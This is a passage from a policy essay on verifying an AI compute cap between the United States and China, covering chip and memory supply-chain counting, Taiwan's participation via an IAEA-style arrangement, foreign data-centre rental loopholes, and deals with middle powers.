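Countries with a strong position in one part of the supply chain could make verification much more reliable. ASML services its machines and so knows where they are, so the Dutch government could help count leading-edge chipmaking capacity. South Korea could help count high-bandwidth memory. An H200 processor carries six stacks of this memory, so six million stacks can equip at most a million H200s. If the memory and processor counts disagree, inspectors know where to start investigating.

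Taiwan has the best records, but Beijing would be unlikely to sign a treaty alongside Taiwan's government. Nuclear inspection offers a way around this. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement with the United States, without treating Taiwan as a state. A similar arrangement for fabs might be acceptable, although TSMC would have to let outsiders see its customers' orders.

The same countries could also undermine an agreement. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) uses an untested qualitative model to describe how a country that has run out of chips, power or engineers at home can keep expanding with foreign infrastructure. A cap that covers only data centres inside the United States and China would miss processors that their firms rent in Malaysia or the Gulf. To close this gap, host governments would have to report large customers, but they earn money by not scrutinising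 customers closely. Japan would add another source of advanced processors if Rapidus succeeded, and French open-weight models would stay available whatever the United States and China agreed.

Most middle powers are hedgers or efficiency seekers with no prospect of AI primacy, so terms that might fail with China could work with them, though they will want something in return for their help. They could report their large data centres and forgo the biggest training runs in exchange for guaranteed processors and copies of capable models to run on their own machines. A copy the country already holds is a firmer assurance than a promise of next year's chips, but it leaves the supplier with nothing to withhold if the country later stops reporting.
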